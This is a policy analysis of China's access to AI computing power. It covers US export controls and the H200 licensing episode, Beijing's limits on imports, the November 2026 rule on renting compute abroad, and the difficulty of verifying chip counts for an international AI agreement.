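Suppose two countries each have 1 million H100e and plan to grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world did over the past year. Country A imports all its chips, and Country B makes its own. Then foreign governments ban chip sales to both:

| Millions of H100e | Country A (imports) | Country B (makes its own) |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the ban | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One year later | 1.0 | 2.6 |
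| Two years later | 1.0 | 6.8 |

On the day of the ban, the national totals are identical, and Country A loses nothing. The ban affects only chips that A has not yet bought, so it matters most when computing power is growing fast. At 2.6-fold annual growth, 62% of the chips a country has at the end of a year are less than a year old. At 1.4-fold growth, the rate implied by China's target for 2030, the share is 29%. A one-year ban would therefore deprive the slower-growing country of less than half as large a share of its year-end chips.

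Few countries fit either column exactly. Country B may need foreign memory or foreign machines for its factories, and a ban on either takes longer to work because the factories can use what they already have. Huawei, for example, is only now running out of the foreign memory it stockpiled before American controls stopped sales.

ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100e can be sorted by what Washington could still do about each part:

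| Source of Chinese companies' compute | Share | What the United States can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 36% | Press the provider to end the service |
| Foreign chips in China, bought legally or smuggled | 32% | Refuse replacements and additions |
| Chips made in China | 32% | Restrict machines and memory for future chips |

Only the rented compute could disappear quickly. MIIT's total excludes it and doesn't separate the other two kinds, so the total could double without showing whether American leverage had grown or shrunk.

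### American controls and the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials writing the first version put too much weight on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and too little on the possibility of using many weaker chips. New controls in October 2023 stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version.

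In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment to its export controls. A month later, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The largest step in the other direction came in January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips to China, but the new rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips below two limits:

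| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second (limit 6,500) | Eligible for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Huawei 910C, for comparison | 12,000 | 3,200 | – |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e). The export limits let China buy a chip that is better than Huawei's 910C but well short of Nvidia's current chips.

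The rule also caps China's total purchases of a chip at half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. The United States collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through on their way to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

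Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match Huawei's expected output for 2026. The committee stresses that the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the license entries, dated December 2025 to May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

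### China's limits on buying

Most of the Nvidia H200 chips approved for export never reached mainland China, mainly because of Beijing. In July 2026 the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived in China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). That month Chinese officials were preparing their own approval system. Companies would have to state how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that companies could use the chips only for training and would have to use Chinese chips for inference. Both accounts of the plan rely on unnamed sources cited by one American news site, The Information.

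ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200 chips in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, but around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Chinese companies may be able to satisfy both governments' rules by keeping their H200 chips in Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing requires most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. But the American rule from January eased sales only to users in China or Macau and kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies elsewhere. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, although it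 is outside the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries of 10,000 per company much better. Nvidia may have booked the rest in another quarter or not yet sold them, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. If that figure is right, Beijing could add 23% to China's official computing power by approving the imports.

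In November Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, and gave no reason. As of late 2026, the American licensing policy still allows China to buy them, but Beijing blocks most imports.

### The rule on renting abroad

US law has not treated providing cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

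BIS moved to close it in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million:

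> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That threshold is very low for training. At 30% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than three years to complete a run the size of Kimi K3's. The threshold is less effective against inference, because separate machines can answer separate queries. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of fifty providers would have 35,000. The rule adds together data centres that share work and data as one system, so whether those chips would be counted together depends largely on how strictly BIS reads that definition.

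The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so the treatment of existing contracts may end up in court.

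The rule also appears to leave a domestic gap, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad but not to chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. It passed the House on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but has not passed the Senate. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that senators have other bills, including one that would have Congress review licences for advanced chips.

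Nvidia had started to tighten its own terms, reportedly telling foreign cloud companies in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The investment bank Jefferies expects the new U.S. rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*). Nobody yet knows how much rented compute the rule will remove.

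### Do controls keep leverage or use it up?

Supporters of controls say that they keep China dependent, and critics say that they teach China to do without. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two things as one. Take an imaginary country that would like 5 million H100e of new chips a year:

| Millions of H100e a year | Open sales | Ban on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | 4.5 | 0 |
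| Domestic chips | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| What a further ban could stop | 4.5 | 0 |

The chip ban cuts China's new computing power by 70%, but it also uses up the other side's leverage over chips, because it leaves no further chip restrictions to threaten. Controls on chip-making machines and memory preserve leverage by keeping China's domestic chip supply small.

By that test, the controls have worked so far. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and the memory shortage limiting it is a direct result of the December 2024 controls. Beijing also allowed in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) put it, which suggests that China doesn't have enough good chips of its own.

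Critics of the export controls also have evidence. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls could encourage evasion and "decoupling", meaning a separate supply chain. Domestic makers' share of the Chinese AI chip market doubled to 30% in 2024. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by September 2023, though the controls were meant to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that market, but this doesn't invalidate his argument.

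The 30% domestic share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban on foreign chips raises that share even if domestic factories make no more chips. If controls had blocked half of the foreign chips Chinese buyers bought that year, the domestic share would have been nearly half with the same output. Production measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) is a better guide, and on that measure China is still far behind.

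The H200 episode is a bigger problem for the critics. If selling chips kept China dependent, Washington could keep its leverage by selling chips while withholding the machines to make them. The January rule came close to that policy, but Beijing mostly declined to buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Critics can plausibly reply that Beijing learned this caution from the bans of 2022 and 2023, but reopening sales evidently doesn't reverse it.

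How much leverage chip controls give the United States depends largely on when it expects to need it. Chinese factories probably can't replace what the controls block before the end of 2028. If Chinese memory production then grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, a foreign ban on finished chips would matter far less by 2030. Chip controls also don't stop distillation.

### Beijing's leverage over its own developers

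China's government has the most direct control over Chinese AI developers. Its import approvals are an example of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation. If the reported system works as described, a company that wants 10,000 H200s has to tell officials what it will train, and officials can choose which developers get the chips. The order to use Chinese chips for inference goes further, since it determines how the company uses the rest of its hardware.

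State-owned operators give Beijing a second means of control, because an operator can favour some tenants over others. China Mobile has contracted for 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. If they were filled with chips at Horinger's density, they would hold 3.4 million H100e, more than the country's official total for September 2026. Some of this capacity may not exist yet, and ByteDance and Alibaba have their own large clusters, so the operators are far from a monopoly.

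National monitoring gives regulators less leverage than its name suggests. The government's platform covers only part of the country's AI chips, and officials say it tracks which chips exist and which are free. Tracking what those chips are computing is much harder, and no published description of the platform includes that ability. A regulator looking for one unauthorized training run would learn more by visiting the few dozen sites with more than 10,000 chips.

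Chips abroad are outside this system, though the companies that rent them are still subject to Chinese law. If the American rule, which is meant to weaken Chinese developers, succeeds and they bring that work home, they will depend more on Chinese chips, state operators and import permits. That would also strengthen Beijing's control over them.

### What an agreement would have to count

An international agreement to limit AI would need each side to trust its count of the other's chips. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about arms control, which often depends on verification, and suggest an international registry of AI chips. No such registry exists, and today's estimates are much too wide to replace one:

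| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute available to Chinese companies (H100e) | 1.8 million | 4.8 million | 2.7 |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 (H100e) | 290,000 | 1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Compute rented from American clouds (H100e) | 670,000 | 9 million | 13 |
| Huawei's output in 2025 (chips) | 200,000 | 805,000 | 4 |
| Chips at Horinger (H100e) | 36,000 | 141,000 | 4 |

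If China agreed to a limit of 3 million H100e, inspectors relying on estimates ranging from 1.8 to 4.8 million couldn't tell whether it was 40% below the limit or 60% above it. China could add a million chips unnoticed, and even if it complied, it could face accusations that it had no way to disprove.

A limit on the size of single training runs would be easier to check, provided that it was high enough. These are the H100s that a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days at 30% of their rated speed:

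| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 (Kimi K3) | 10,000 | An eighth of Horinger |
| 10^26 | 43,000 | Half of Horinger |
| 10^27 | 430,000 | Five Horingers |

The last of these would need roughly 500 megawatts with recent Nvidia chips, or 900 megawatts with chips like Horinger's. Satellites would very probably find a single site that large, even if nobody could tell exactly what was in it. A run of K3's size could fit in an ordinary data centre, and the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is equivalent to more than a hundred clusters big enough for such a run. An agreement banning runs of K3's size would need inspectors inside the buildings.

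Governments could get better counts by requiring chip makers to share their sales records, which could provide a good starting total. Chips already in use are harder to count, and so is Huawei's production, which outsiders have had no way to check. Chinese inspectors would have a similar problem with Google, which rarely reveals where its own AI chips are.

Export controls both help and hinder such a count. The January and November rules require exporters and data centres to identify their remote users, which produces the records an agreement would need. But owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them from any registry, and the count becomes less accurate as controls raise the value of hidden chips.

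### What 5G adds

5G gives China another kind of influence, because operators that buy equipment from Huawei or ZTE need their software updates and spare parts for years. Only a handful of companies in the world can supply a complete 5G radio network, and replacing the equipment is slow and expensive. A customer can still choose to end this dependence, as Britain did in 2020 when it decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, though it gave operators until the end of 2027 to do so.

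Technical standards are a second source of influence. Companies from many countries negotiate the 5G standard, and those whose patented inventions end up in it collect fees from everyone who uses it. The number of base stations in China is a poor measure of either kind of influence. China's large home market helps its manufacturers spread their costs, but a new base station in Sichuan gives Beijing no influence over an operator in Brazil. Equipment contracts abroad and China's share of the patents essential to the standard would be much better measures.

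Neither kind of leverage gives much control over the training of AI models. If Huawei stopped supporting a country's 5G network, phone users would suffer, but training clusters would keep running because they connect over fibre. The link to AI would be closer if Huawei could also sell AI chips to its telecom customers and make them dependent on it for both, but for now it can't make enough chips even for China.
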